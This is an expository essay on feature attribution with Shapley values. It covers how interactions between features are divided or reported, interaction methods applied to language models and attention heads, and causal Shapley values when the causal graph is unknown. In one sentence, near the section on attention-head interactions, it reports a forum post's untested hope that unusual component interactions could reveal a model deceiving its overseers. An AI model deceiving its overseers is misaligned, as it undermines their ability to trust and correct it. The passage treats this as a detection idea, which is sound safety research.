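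For example, suppose that degrees have no effect on jobs, and that everyone with a well-paid job, and nobody else, drives a company car. A degree secures a loan only for applicants with a company car, so the car modifies the degree's effect. But the degree interacts with the job, not the car, because giving an applicant a car would change nothing.

When there is only effect modification, it makes sense to name the treatment as the cause, because the modifier may not cause anything. An interaction gives no such reason to choose one variable. The degree's effect is 1 for people with well-paid jobs and 0 for people without, and the job's effect is 1 for people with degrees and 0 for people without. The difference is 1 in both cases, so either variable can serve as the condition for the other. We might name the rarer one as the cause, as people do with the spark, but that choice depends on how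 common the two are and on what we regard as normal. If degrees lead to well-paid jobs, it is also awkward to call the job a background condition, because the degree changes it.

### Bricks and mortar

The geneticist Richard Lewontin went further and denied that interacting causes have separate shares at all. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) considers two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count the bricks each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick wouldn't tell us how much each contributed. Lewontin argues that, in the same way, nobody can split a person's height into inches from genes and inches from the environment. When causes interact, he writes, "it becomes conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values to the causes"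 of a single event.

Geneticists had tried to avoid this problem by dividing up variation instead, asking how much of the difference between people comes from differences in their genes. Lewontin replies that this is a different question, and its answer describes one population at one time. He imagines two genotypes that respond differently to temperature, so that each does better at some temperatures. If temperatures are spread evenly, neither is better on average, and the interaction is strong. If most of the population lives at the cold end, the same analysis gives a large genetic effect and hardly any interaction. Measurements of fruit-fly larvae from many genetic lines at three temperatures show that real responses cross in this way.

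The loan example behaves the same way when the degree and the job's noise are the players. Suppose the proportion of applicants with degrees rises from 1/2 to 9/10, while the bank's rule and the effect of a degree on jobs stay the same. The shares of variance then change:

| Applicants with a degree | Degree alone | Job's noise alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 9/10 | 23% | 69% | 8% |

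The graph is identical in both rows, but the main source of variation has changed. Lewontin also warns that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. If only one applicant in ten has a degree, the variance of the bank's decisions is about 0.07. If every applicant has one, degrees no longer vary, but the variance rises to about 0.19 because the outcome now depends on who has a well-paid job.

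Lewontin allows one exception, when the effects of genes and environment add up without interacting. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, and an analysis of variance can recover the real effects. He thinks researchers assume the effects are additive far too readily.

He goes too far in saying that we can assign amounts only if the causes are "utterly independent", because interacting causes can also have effects of their own. If an output is x1 + x2 + x1x2 and both features change from 0 to 1, it rises by 3. Each feature would have added 1 alone, so only the remaining 1 is joint. The division depends on the starting point, as it did with degrees. If both features start at 1, changing either one alone to 0 lowers the output by 2. But once an explanation specifies a starting point, the bricks-and-mortar argument applies only to the joint part.

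A defender of Shapley values can also accept the argument and still pay each man half the wages. The defender then keeps the equal split as a convention but gives up the claim that it measures a cause. Gao and Zhao's explainability measure doesn't need to divide the interaction, because its values for genes and environment may overlap.

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's essay on different grounds. He argues that its examples blur the difference between an effect, such as the average advantage of one plant variety, and a measurable factor, such as a particular gene, and so hide how hard it is to get from one to the other. This criticism matters for genetics, where the factors are often unknown. It doesn't help to divide the bank's decision, where the factors and the rule are both known and the joint part still has no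 owner.

### Choosing one variable in advance

A hospital may want to know how everything else changes the effect of a single variable, such as a treatment. Ter-Minassian, Clivio and colleagues (2023) propose a method for this in *PWSHAP*. The analyst picks one binary variable, called the treatment, and draws a graph in which it is an ancestor of the outcome. The remaining features are covariates.

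For any set S of covariates, the method compares the expected output with and without the treatment, given this person's values for S:

Ψ(S) = v(S and T = 1) − v(S and T = 0),

where v is the conditional value function. This is closely related to ordinary conditional Shapley values. The treatment's marginal contribution to S equals Ψ(S) multiplied by t − P(T = 1 given S), where t is 1 if the person had the treatment and 0 otherwise. The second factor is large when the person's treatment was unexpected.

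In the loan example, suppose the degree is the treatment. Ψ is 3/4 when the job is unknown and 1 when we know the applicant has a well-paid job. Half of all applicants have no degree, and neither do 1/4 of those with well-paid jobs, so the marginal contributions are 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 and 1/4 × 1 = 1/4. Their average is 5/16, as before.

PWSHAP defines the effect along the path through a covariate as Ψ with all covariates known minus Ψ with that covariate unknown, without taking this average. For our applicant, the effect along the path through the job is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. For an applicant without a well-paid job, it is 0 − 3/4 = −3/4. Each value is the amount by which knowing about the job changes the estimated effect of the degree.

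If an experimenter assigns the treatment at random, Ter-Minassian and colleagues interpret the result as moderation, meaning the covariate changes the size of the treatment's effect. In their example, the outcome contains βT and α₁TC₁, along with similar terms for a second covariate, and C₁ is uniform between 0 and 1. The path through C₁ gets α₁(c₁ − 1/2), the part of the interaction that comes from this person's C₁ being above or below its average of 1/2. They point out that causal Shapley values would merge this with the treatment's main effect into a single "direct" effect.

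The calculation uses only the dependence between features, and the directions of the arrows affect only how the analyst interprets the result. If jobs lead to degrees, the path through the job still gets 1/4, but the job is now a common cause of the degree and the decision instead of a mediator. Ter-Minassian and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an analyst who gets an arrow wrong will misread the number but won't change it. They also acknowledge that when a covariate is both a common cause and a moderator, as the job would be in this example, its number can't separate the two roles.

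Unlike Shapley values, the method's path effects needn't add up to anything meaningful. Suppose a model multiplies a randomly assigned treatment by two independent covariates, each uniform between 0 and 1, and both covariates equal 1 for a particular person. The treatment's effect on her is 1, but the method gives 1/4 for the average effect and 1/2 for each of the two paths, which add up to 5/4. The method also needs both treated and untreated people at every combination of covariates, so it can't handle a degree that fully determines the job.

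PWSHAP describes each interaction as a change in the effect of the treatment, which the analyst has already chosen. If the analyst chooses the job as the treatment instead of the degree, the loan applicant's numbers are again 3/4, 1 and 1/4, but they now describe how the degree changes the effect of the job. A doctor has a good reason to choose the drug as the treatment rather than the patient's age, since only the drug can be changed. The arrow between the degree and the job provides no such reason to choose one over the other.

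## Should the interaction be reported instead of divided?

If the interaction belongs to neither feature alone, an explanation can report it separately instead of dividing it. Rather than giving 5/16 to each feature, the bank could list the loan applicant's marginal dividends: 1/8 for the degree, 1/8 for the job and 3/8 for having both. She would then see that most of the result depended on the combination.

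Keeping the joint term separate helps when someone wants to remove a feature's influence from a model. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) proposes doing this for a protected feature by dropping every term that involves it. If the bank isn't allowed to consider degrees, we subtract the degree's 1/8 and the joint 3/8 from the applicant's output of 1. That leaves 1/2, the approval rate for someone with a well-paid job and a randomly drawn degree status. Subtracting the degree's Shapley value instead would leave 11/16, which still includes half of the interaction.

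Halving an interaction can also make a feature seem irrelevant. Hiabu and colleagues use the model x1 + x2 + 2x1x2, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.3. If x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.7, the first feature's own dividend is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its marginal Shapley value is zero. They conclude that when features are correlated, an explanation of a single prediction must state every interaction to be meaningful. But the same cancellation can happen when the features are independent, for example at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1.

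### SHAP interaction values

A term for every subset soon makes an explanation too long to read, so most methods stop at pairs. They then need a rule for effects that involve three or more features. The oldest is the Shapley interaction index, which Guillermo Owen proposed for pairs in 1972 and Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended to larger sets in 1999. It starts from the joint effect of features i and j when the features in T are already present:

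Δ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

When T is empty, this is the pair's dividend. The index is a weighted average over all coalitions T that contain neither i nor j:

I(ij) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × Δ(T).

The weights are those Shapley's formula would use if i and j were a single player. In terms of dividends, each pair gets d(S)/(|S| − 1) from every set S that contains both of its features.

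Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, turned this index into SHAP interaction values, which form a table with a row and a column for each feature. They put half of I(ij) in row i, column j, and the other half in row j, column i. The diagonal holds the rest of each feature's Shapley value, which they call its main effect. For the loan applicant, the table is

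| | Degree | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 1/8 | 3/16 |
| Job | 3/16 | 1/8 |

Each row adds up to 5/16, so the method still divides the interaction equally. A reader can undo the division by adding the two cells, but someone who looks at only one cell will see half of the joint effect.

Lundberg and colleagues also tested whether equal division matches people's intuitions. They showed 34 people a decision tree in which having both a fever and a cough raises a disease risk score from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. An equal split was the most popular answer. But because the question asked for a division, the answers don't show whether people would have preferred to leave the 60 points undivided.

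With three features, the index can exaggerate interactions. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) gives the example of the model x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1x2x3, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Each of the three pairs gets c/2, for a total of 3c/2, although the interaction is worth only c. The main effects have to shrink to compensate. The paper gives each main effect as 1 − c/3, but the terms add up to the output only if it is 1 − c/6. If c is above 6, a feature that adds 1 on its own therefore has a negative main effect.

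### A committee with two different explanations

Dhamdhere and colleagues propose the Shapley-Taylor index instead. The analyst chooses the largest set size to report. If that size is two, each single feature gets only its own dividend, and the index divides each larger set's dividend equally among the pairs inside that set. In the example above, each single feature gets 1 and each pair gets c/3.

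The interaction distribution axiom sets this index apart. Suppose a game produces something only when every member of a set T is present. Under this axiom, a smaller group within T gets nothing unless it has the largest size the analyst reports. An explanation that stops at pairs therefore can't give any of a three-way effect to single features.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, reject this axiom because they think it favours the largest reported sets too much. They use weighted least squares to choose terms so that the sum of the terms inside each coalition is as close as possible to its worth. The weights are those that produce ordinary Shapley values when the explanation contains only single features. Both indices satisfy versions of the four Shapley axioms, so those axioms give no basis for choosing between them.

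The three-member committee that decides by majority, where each pair has a dividend of 1 and the trio has a dividend of −2, shows how much the two indices can differ.

| Index | Each member | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/3 | 0 |

Both sets of terms add up to 1, but Shapley-Taylor assigns all of it to interactions between members, while Faith-Shap assigns all of it to the members individually. Shapley-Taylor adds a third of the trio's dividend of −2 to each pair's dividend of 1, which leaves each pair with 1/3. Faith-Shap adds half of the trio's dividend, which leaves each pair with 0, and raises each member's term to 1/3 to keep the total at 1. Over the six coalitions of one or two members, Faith-Shap's squared error is half that of Shapley-Taylor.

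Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise the Shapley interaction index for giving every pair zero in this game, since a majority seems to depend entirely on interaction. The same criticism applies to Faith-Shap, because the two methods always give pairs the same values when there are three players.

Tsai and colleagues support Faith-Shap with an example of 11 workers. One worker alone produces nothing, while a group of two or more produces 1 per person minus 0.1 for each pair in it. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair +0.1 and each worker zero. Faith-Shap gives each pair −0.091 and each worker 0.95, which Tsai and colleagues prefer because every pair reduces output. But two workers together produce 1.9, while each alone produces nothing, so a positive value for the pair also reflects a real effect. The right choice depends on whether the reader cares more about small groups or large ones.

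### Matching the explanation to the model

These disagreements disappear if the explanation includes sets as large as the model's largest interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg show this with n-Shapley values, where n is the largest set size in the explanation. These are the ordinary Shapley values when n = 1, SHAP interaction values with the two halves of each pair added together when n = 2, and the dividends when n equals the number of features. For each n, the sets of size n get their Shapley interaction index, and the method corrects the smaller sets' terms to keep the total the same.

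Suppose a model is a sum of functions that each use at most n features. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that under the marginal value function, n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all give the same terms, and that these terms are the dividends. The bank's rule uses two features, so all three methods give 1/8, 1/8 and 3/8. For the committee, the methods disagree only because an explanation limited to pairs has no term for the three-way effect.

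The case n = 1 covers the additive models that Kelen and colleagues recommend, but n-Shapley values also let an analyst keep a model with interactions and measure them. With the conditional value function, the result is guaranteed only if the features are independent.

Interactions among many features are hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested checkerboard functions, in which the output alternates between 0 and 1 like the colours of the squares. They could measure a three-way interaction precisely given enough samples. They could detect a seven-way interaction but not measure it precisely, even with a million samples. Small samples also produced false effects among smaller sets of features.

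### Measuring what single scores leave out

An analyst can also keep one score per feature and add a warning about interactions. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) calculate a residual for each feature as such a warning. For feature i, they look for a game in which adding i to a coalition changes its worth by the same amount as in the real game, and adding any other feature changes nothing. An exact match exists only if i adds the same amount to every coalition. Otherwise, they use the closest match by least squares. In that closest game, the worth of the full set of features is i's Shapley value, and the remaining mismatches form i's residual.

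With two features, the residual's length is half the absolute value of the pair's dividend. In the loan example, it is 3/16 under the marginal value function and 1/16 under the conditional one. The length doesn't show the interaction's sign.

Residuals can differ between models that have the same Shapley values. If x1, x2 and x3 are independent with averages of zero, the models x1 + x2 + x3 and x1 + 2x2x3 both give every feature a Shapley value of 1 when all three equal 1. The residuals of x2 and x3 are nonzero only in the second model. There, the residual of the two as a group is zero, which shows that they interact only with each other.

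Kumar and colleagues also trained a decision tree to predict whether an office was occupied from the time of day and the light level. The average prediction was 0.24. For one case, knowing the light level alone raised it to 0.40, knowing the hour alone raised it to 0.25, and knowing both lowered it to 0.01. Light raised the prediction by 0.16 when it came first and lowered it by 0.24 when it came second. Its Shapley value of −0.04 makes light look unimportant, but its residual is large. The calculation is practical only for up to 20 or 30 features, and nobody has yet tested whether the warning helps people make better decisions.

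### Interactions in language models

A language model's input can contain hundreds of words, far more than the roughly 20 features that earlier interaction methods could handle. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) raises the limit to about 1,000 features by assuming that only a few interactions matter. The method masks different groups of words and records how the output changes. It uses an error-correcting code to choose which words to mask, so it can identify the important interactions without checking every combination.

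In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word methods give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, while *SPEX* finds that they matter as a pair. Across three datasets, it predicted the outputs for randomly masked inputs up to 20% better than single-feature methods. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, its top three-way interaction was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

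*SPEX* also helped explain a mistake by GPT-4o mini. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. A four-way interaction between both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" pushed it towards this wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the original puzzle too closely.

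*SPEX* can need tens of thousands of model runs for one explanation. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce this about tenfold in *ProxySPEX* by training decision trees to predict the language model's outputs on masked inputs. This works because interactions among many features usually occur alongside interactions among fewer of them. When they removed one feature from an important interaction, the remaining set was also important more than 80% of the time. Their explanations predicted the model's outputs on masked inputs 15% to 25% better than single-feature explanations did, and about 200 terms were enough even for film reviews of several hundred words.

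*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) also uses trees, but then corrects for the trees' errors. Its method was more accurate than *ProxySPEX* across 54 datasets, including text and images. It works with thousands of features.

These results are good evidence that language models combine words in ways that scores for single words miss, but weaker evidence against Shapley values themselves. The test in *SPEX* and *ProxySPEX* hides about half of the input at a time and measures how well an explanation predicts the output. Shapley values are instead a best fit under weights that emphasise very small and very large coalitions, and they are meant to divide up one prediction.

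### Interactions between a network's parts

The players can also be parts of a network. Butler and colleagues switched off attention heads, the components that move information between words, in an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They then chose which heads to remove while keeping the model accurate on history questions. When they took interactions into account, the reduced models were more accurate than when they scored each head separately.

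MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris had proposed a general version of this idea in a forum post, *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*. They replace inputs or components with values from other cases, then split the output into an average, a term for each part, and a term for each combination of parts. They warn that "if you aren't measuring interactions", you are assuming they are zero. This is a fair criticism of tests that remove one part at a time. Shapley values do count interactions, but divide them among the features, so the interactions can't be seen separately.

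Their examples include a classifier that recognises French. Replacing one word with an English one barely affects its answer, because the other words are enough, but replacing all of them changes it. Similarly, some attention heads do a job only when the heads that usually do it are missing. As a check that takes little compute, MacLeod and colleagues suggest removing several heads together and comparing the effect with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. A difference proves there is an interaction, but a match doesn't rule one out, because several interactions could cancel out.

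The post expresses the hope that an unfamiliar interaction, such as two components starting to work together in a new way, could reveal a model that is deceiving its overseers, but it doesn't test this.

The formula from MacLeod and colleagues also shows that a joint term can be measured in more than one way. It gives the loan applicant 1/4 for the degree, 1/4 for the job and 1/8 for the pair, whereas the marginal method gives the pair 3/8. Both methods start from the real average output of 3/8, but MacLeod and colleagues measure what one feature adds relative to the average for independently drawn features, which is 1/4. The pair's term then measures how far the joint result goes beyond what the usual association between degrees and jobs would produce.

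### The cost of a longer explanation

The number of possible interaction terms grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features have 45 pairs, while 1,000 have 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. For tree models, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives a fast way to compute SHAP interaction values, but the method repeats the SHAP calculation for each feature. Thies and colleagues prove that, for sets of k ≥ 2 features out of n, the worst-case variance of their correction is proportional to n^(k−1). They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, unless the analyst can run the model very many times.

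Longer explanations are also harder to read. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues say that interactions are harder to understand than single scores. A list of terms may not be the simplest explanation, either. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that when a model classifies a case by its most similar known cases, an analyst can explain the prediction by showing those cases, however complex the interactions are.

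Separate interaction terms also depend on the choice of value function. The applicant's joint term, for example, is positive under the marginal value function and negative under the conditional one. The language-model studies replace missing words with a mask, whereas the marginal function would use a word from another sentence and the conditional function would use a likely replacement. Some of the interactions they find may come from how the model responds to masks.

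Reporting an interaction as a separate term also doesn't establish whether it is synergy or redundancy. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of models that control robots, describes a positive term as "consistent with complementarity" and a negative one as consistent with either redundancy or one input suppressing another. Kang and colleagues are less cautious and take negative interactions between parts of a dog in a picture as a sign of redundancy. But an OR rule also gives a negative term, even when the features are independent.

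Dhamdhere and colleagues make a similar assumption about a model of house prices. Its most influential pairs of features acted as substitutes, with joint effects opposite in sign to their separate effects. They think this is because the features were correlated. However, they replaced each missing feature with its average, so correlation alone couldn't produce a joint effect. The model must have combined the features non-additively, although correlated training data may have led it to do so.

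Reporting the marginal and conditional terms side by side would help, because a nonzero marginal term always indicates synergy, and any difference between the two terms comes from dependence between the features.

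## What is lost when the causal graph is unknown?

Anyone with a model and its data can report marginal and conditional terms without a causal graph. But these terms don't show which of two dependent features causes the other, and in many applications nobody knows.

### One dataset, several right answers

Three graphs fit the loan data equally well: one with an arrow from degree to job, one with the reverse arrow, and one with only a common cause. Data on more applicants would make the proportions more precise but wouldn't favour any of the graphs.

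An attribution method that uses only the model, the case and the joint distribution of the features must give the same answer whichever causal graph is true, because those inputs are the same for every candidate graph. If the right answer depends on the graph, the method must be wrong for some graphs, whatever formula it uses. Ma and Tourani (2020) reach a related conclusion in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*. They analyse Shapley values in networks of dependent variables and find that a variable's Shapley value doesn't reflect its causal relationship with the outcome.

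Suppose causal Shapley values are the right answer. The table gives them for our applicant, who has a degree and a well-paid job, and for another applicant who has only a degree.

| True graph | Has both: degree | Has both: job | Degree only: degree | Degree only: job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees lead to jobs | 7/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | −9/16 |
| Jobs lead to degrees | 3/16 | 7/16 | 1/16 | −7/16 |
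| Common cause only | 5/16 | 5/16 | 1/16 | −7/16 |

For our applicant, reversing the arrow moves 1/4, two fifths of the total to be explained, from one feature to the other and changes which feature matters more. For the other applicant, the degree counts slightly in her favour and the job counts heavily against her in every row, so not knowing the graph matters much less.

An analyst who has to give our applicant a single pair of numbers could defend 5/16 each, because that answer is never wrong by more than 1/8 and any other pair could be wrong by more. It is still wrong if either arrow is the true one. In general, for two features, the midpoint between the causal Shapley values for the two possible arrows is the average of the marginal and conditional Shapley values.

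The problem remains even when the features are independent. In the earlier example of a product W1 × W2, W2 was W1 multiplied by noise, and W2's noise explained the whole outcome. Gao and Zhao find that if W1 were instead W2 multiplied by noise, W1's noise would explain all of it.

This is all true only if the right attribution depends on how the real features were caused. Janzing and colleagues think it doesn't, because they explain only the program, so they lose nothing when the graph is unknown.

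### Breakfast and diabetes

Without a graph, an attribution can also have a misleading sign. In an example from *cc-Shapley*, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has already eaten breakfast. The reading is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 for 15% of patients and 0 for the rest. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. One breakfast has no effect on whether a patient has diabetes.

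We can use these equations to calculate the probability that a patient with a carbohydrate intake of 100 and a reading of 140 has diabetes.

| What the doctor knows | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Neither | 15% |
| Breakfast only | 15% |
| Glucose only | 61% |
| Both | 2% |

A reading of 140 looks alarming to a doctor who doesn't know about the breakfast. After a meal that size, we would expect about 125 without diabetes and 165 with it.

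The conditional Shapley values are −0.30 for breakfast and +0.17 for glucose. Breakfast has no dividend of its own, so its value is half the pair's dividend of −0.59. Someone who saw only the attributions might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

The causal graph shows why that is wrong. Breakfast and diabetes both have arrows into glucose, so glucose is a collider, a variable that two arrows point to. Once we know a collider's value, learning about one of its causes changes the probability of the other. Here, learning about the breakfast makes diabetes less likely because the breakfast accounts for the high reading. In a different graph, the same negative number could mean that a feature lowers the risk.

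The mistake can make a real effect appear reversed. In a second simulated example from *cc-Shapley*, a high body-mass index raises the risk of diabetes, but its Shapley values were negative because body-mass index and diabetes both affect the blood measurements.

The proposed remedy measures how a feature is associated with the outcome after an intervention on the other features:

E[ Y | X_j, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ],

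averaged over sets S with the usual Shapley weights. If someone sets the glucose level from outside, it is no longer evidence of diabetes, so there is nothing for breakfast to account for and it gets zero. Glucose keeps its +0.17. Intervening on every feature, as do-Shapley values do, would give zero to both, because neither causes diabetes.

*cc-Shapley* acknowledges that its attributions generally don't add up to the total. In this case they add up to +0.17, although the patient's probability of diabetes is 0.13 *below* average. Adding breakfast first, because it affects glucose, avoids this by giving glucose the entire interaction. Breakfast still gets zero, and glucose gets −0.13, which makes sense because 140 is closer to the 125 we would expect without diabetes.

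### What a partial order buys

Analysts rarely know the complete causal graph, but they often know that some features come before others. Heskes and colleagues use this knowledge to sort features into ordered groups. Each group may affect later ones, and the analyst doesn't have to specify any arrows within a group. The result is a chain graph, which has arrows between groups and undirected links inside them.

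The analyst must also say why the features within each group depend on each other. Fixing one feature changes the others if they affect one another, but not if a hidden common cause links them. To simulate an intervention, the method goes through the groups in order and draws each missing feature from its distribution given the values in earlier groups. When features in a group affect one another, the draw also depends on any features in that group that the intervention has fixed.

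In their bike-rental study, Heskes and colleagues grouped the features into time trend, season and weather, in that causal order. This order settles the causal direction for 14 of the 21 pairs of features, and they didn't have to work out how temperature, humidity and wind affect one another.

In *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, Olsen explains how to run such an analysis with the R package shapr. One setting lists the groups in order, another states which groups have a hidden common cause, and a third restricts the calculation to orders that put causes first. With that restriction, the bike example requires only 20 of the 128 possible sets of features. The original code for causal Shapley values assumed normally distributed features, but shapr also supports methods for other distributions.

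If the analyst specifies no causal order, shapr computes conditional Shapley values. These equal the causal ones if all the dependence between features comes from mutual influence, just as marginal values do if it all comes from common causes. Anyone who interprets either version causally is therefore assuming a causal graph, and a rather unlikely one for most data.

A chain graph can't represent every kind of partial knowledge. The analyst has to give a single explanation for all the dependence within a group, and the method assumes that no hidden cause links features in different groups. If degrees lead to jobs but family wealth affects both, the analyst can't describe the situation correctly either by ordering degrees and jobs or by putting them in the same group.

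### Learning the graph from data

Data can rule out some graphs when there are three or more variables. In the breakfast example, breakfast and diabetes are independent, but they become dependent once we know the glucose reading. If there are no hidden causes and no effects that happen to cancel, this pattern shows that both arrows point into glucose. If glucose were instead the middle of a chain or a common cause, breakfast and diabetes would be dependent until we knew the glucose reading, and then independent.

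The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, searches for such patterns. It starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent, either on their own or given some of the other variables. Finally, it looks for colliders and uses them to direct as many of the remaining links as it can. Given only the degree and the job, it would leave the link between them undirected.

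Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) build on this algorithm in *Causal SHAP*. After finding a graph, they estimate the strength of each arrow by regression, averaging over the possible directions when the data don't determine which is right. They multiply the strengths along each path from a feature to the outcome, then add the products to get the feature's causal strength. They then compute Shapley values with simulated interventions, multiply each by the feature's share of the total causal strength, and rescale the results so that they add up correctly.

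They tested this on simulated data in which smoking and stress both raise the risk of lung cancer and lead people to drink more coffee, which has no effect on cancer. They used ordinary SHAP values computed without coffee as the correct answer.

| Feature | Reference value | Causal SHAP | Kernel SHAP | Causes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 5.22 | 5.35 | 3.24 | 5.94 |
| Stress | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 1.91 |
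| Coffee | Left out | 0 | 1.95 | −0.08 |

Kernel SHAP is a standard way to estimate marginal Shapley values, so its 1.95 for coffee suggests that the model used coffee to make its predictions. An attribution of zero for coffee is right for someone who wants to prevent cancer but would mislead someone checking the model. The reference values also leave coffee out by design, so they favour a method that gives it zero.

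In a second simulation, diet and sleep affected heart disease only through body-mass index. Causal SHAP came closest to the reference values overall, but its attribution for sleep was 2.24 instead of 3.64. Both simulations used linear equations, so they contained no synergy.

Ng and colleagues tested Causal SHAP on real medical data by adding features from most to least important and measuring how well the model separated patients with and without a disease. Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 for irritable bowel syndrome and 0.6271 for colorectal cancer, where 0.5 is guessing. The best competing methods scored 0.8589 and 0.6263. These gaps are less than 0.001, while the standard deviations between runs were around 0.02. Features that help prediction also raise the score whether or not they are causes.

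Errors in the discovered graph carry over to the attributions. If the discovery algorithm removes a real arrow, a feature may lose its only path to the outcome and get zero credit. If it reverses the arrow in the loan example, the causal Shapley values of 7/16 and 3/16 swap. Even an arrow of zero strength can shift credit if the method adds causes before their effects.

Causal discovery can also fail on the kind of synergy that is hardest to divide. Suppose the outcome is the exclusive-or of two fair coins. Each coin on its own is independent of the outcome, so the PC algorithm would immediately remove both links to the outcome, even though the coins together determine it. Causal SHAP would then have no causal strengths to use.

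Causal SHAP's final rescaling can also go wrong even when the causal graph is correct. Suppose two features have Shapley values of +3 and −2, and their shares of causal strength are 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying each value by its share gives +0.6 and −1.6, which add up to −1 instead of the original +1. The rescaling then multiplies both by −1 to restore that total, so each feature ends up with the wrong sign.

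Stronger assumptions can determine more arrows. If all effects are linear and the noise isn't normally distributed, the DirectLiNGAM algorithm can recover the whole graph. *cc-Shapley* used it on 3,000 simulated systems that met these conditions. But real data may not meet them, and DirectLiNGAM, like PC, assumes there are no hidden common causes. Ng and colleagues leave hidden causes, and the problem of combining several possible graphs, to future work.

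### What a complete graph leaves open

Knowing every arrow may still not be enough to determine the attributions, as the example of unrecorded family wealth showed. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* proves that do-Shapley values are identifiable exactly when the effect of setting each single feature is identifiable. In that example, the bank can work out the effect of setting the job but not of setting the degree, so the do-Shapley values are not identifiable.

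Software may not show that an effect isn't identifiable. A causal model like the one Parafita and colleagues train still produces a number for such an effect, but another model that fits the data equally well could produce a different one.

Attributions based on noise or on counterfactuals need even more than identifiable interventions. Gao and Zhao give an example with the graph W1 → W2 → outcome, in which the outcome equals W2 and there are no hidden causes. W1 and an independent noise term E are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. Two different equations for W2 produce the same data:

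| Equation for W2 | W1 alone explains | Noise alone explains | Their interaction explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 + E | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| W1 + W1 × E | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Dividing the interaction equally would give W1 50% in the top row and 75% in the bottom row. As in the earlier product example, even an experiment that sets W1 can't distinguish the two equations.

The assumption that people keep the same rank selects the top row here. Gao and Zhao note that, for a single variable, this assumption gives the smallest total explainability consistent with the graph and data, so their estimates for sex and education in the income study are best read as lower bounds. In general, no simple formula gives bounds on an interaction.

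Hidden common causes make interactions even harder to isolate. Gao and Zhao suggest treating variables that share a hidden cause as one large factor, because analysts generally can't separate the variables' interaction from the dependence that the hidden cause creates. The analyst then reports one joint amount for these variables without dividing it among them.

### Reporting a range

When several graphs are plausible, an analyst can compute the attributions under each and report the lowest and highest values. If an effect isn't identifiable under one of the graphs, that graph gives a range instead of a single value, and the reported range covers that too.

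Suppose jobs don't affect degrees, but family wealth might affect both. Let q be the probability that an applicant without a degree would have a well-paid job if she had one. For our applicant, the degree's causal Shapley value is then 1/4 + q/4. Each further assumption about q narrows the range:

| Assumptions | Degree | Job |
|---|---|---|
| The graph has no cycles | 1/8 to 1/2 | 1/8 to 1/2 |
| Also, jobs don't affect degrees | 1/4 to 1/2 | 1/8 to 3/8 |
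| Also, a degree never costs anyone a well-paid job | 5/16 to 1/2 | 1/8 to 5/16 |
| Also, applicants without degrees would do no better with one than graduates do | 5/16 to 7/16 | 3/16 to 5/16 |
| Also, nothing else affects both | 7/16 | 3/16 |

In the third row, q must be at least 1/4, because a quarter of applicants without degrees already have well-paid jobs. In the fourth, it can be at most 3/4, the share of graduates with well-paid jobs. From the third row on, the degree gets at least as much credit as the job, though the degree's exact share is unknown. A reader who rejects one of the assumptions can use the row above it.

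Averaging over graphs would hide this information. If the two arrows seem equally likely, averaging 7/16 and 3/16 gives the degree an attribution of 5/16, which neither arrow produces. The range describes uncertainty about causes, so unlike a confidence interval, it wouldn't shrink with more data of the same kind.

As features are added, the number of possible graphs soon becomes too large to list. Without hidden causes, two features allow three graphs, three allow 25, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) describes combining the ranges from all possible graphs for two variables but notes that this is difficult for larger systems. Its method trains a neural network on many simulated causal systems so the network can estimate bounds for new data without a separate calculation for each problem.

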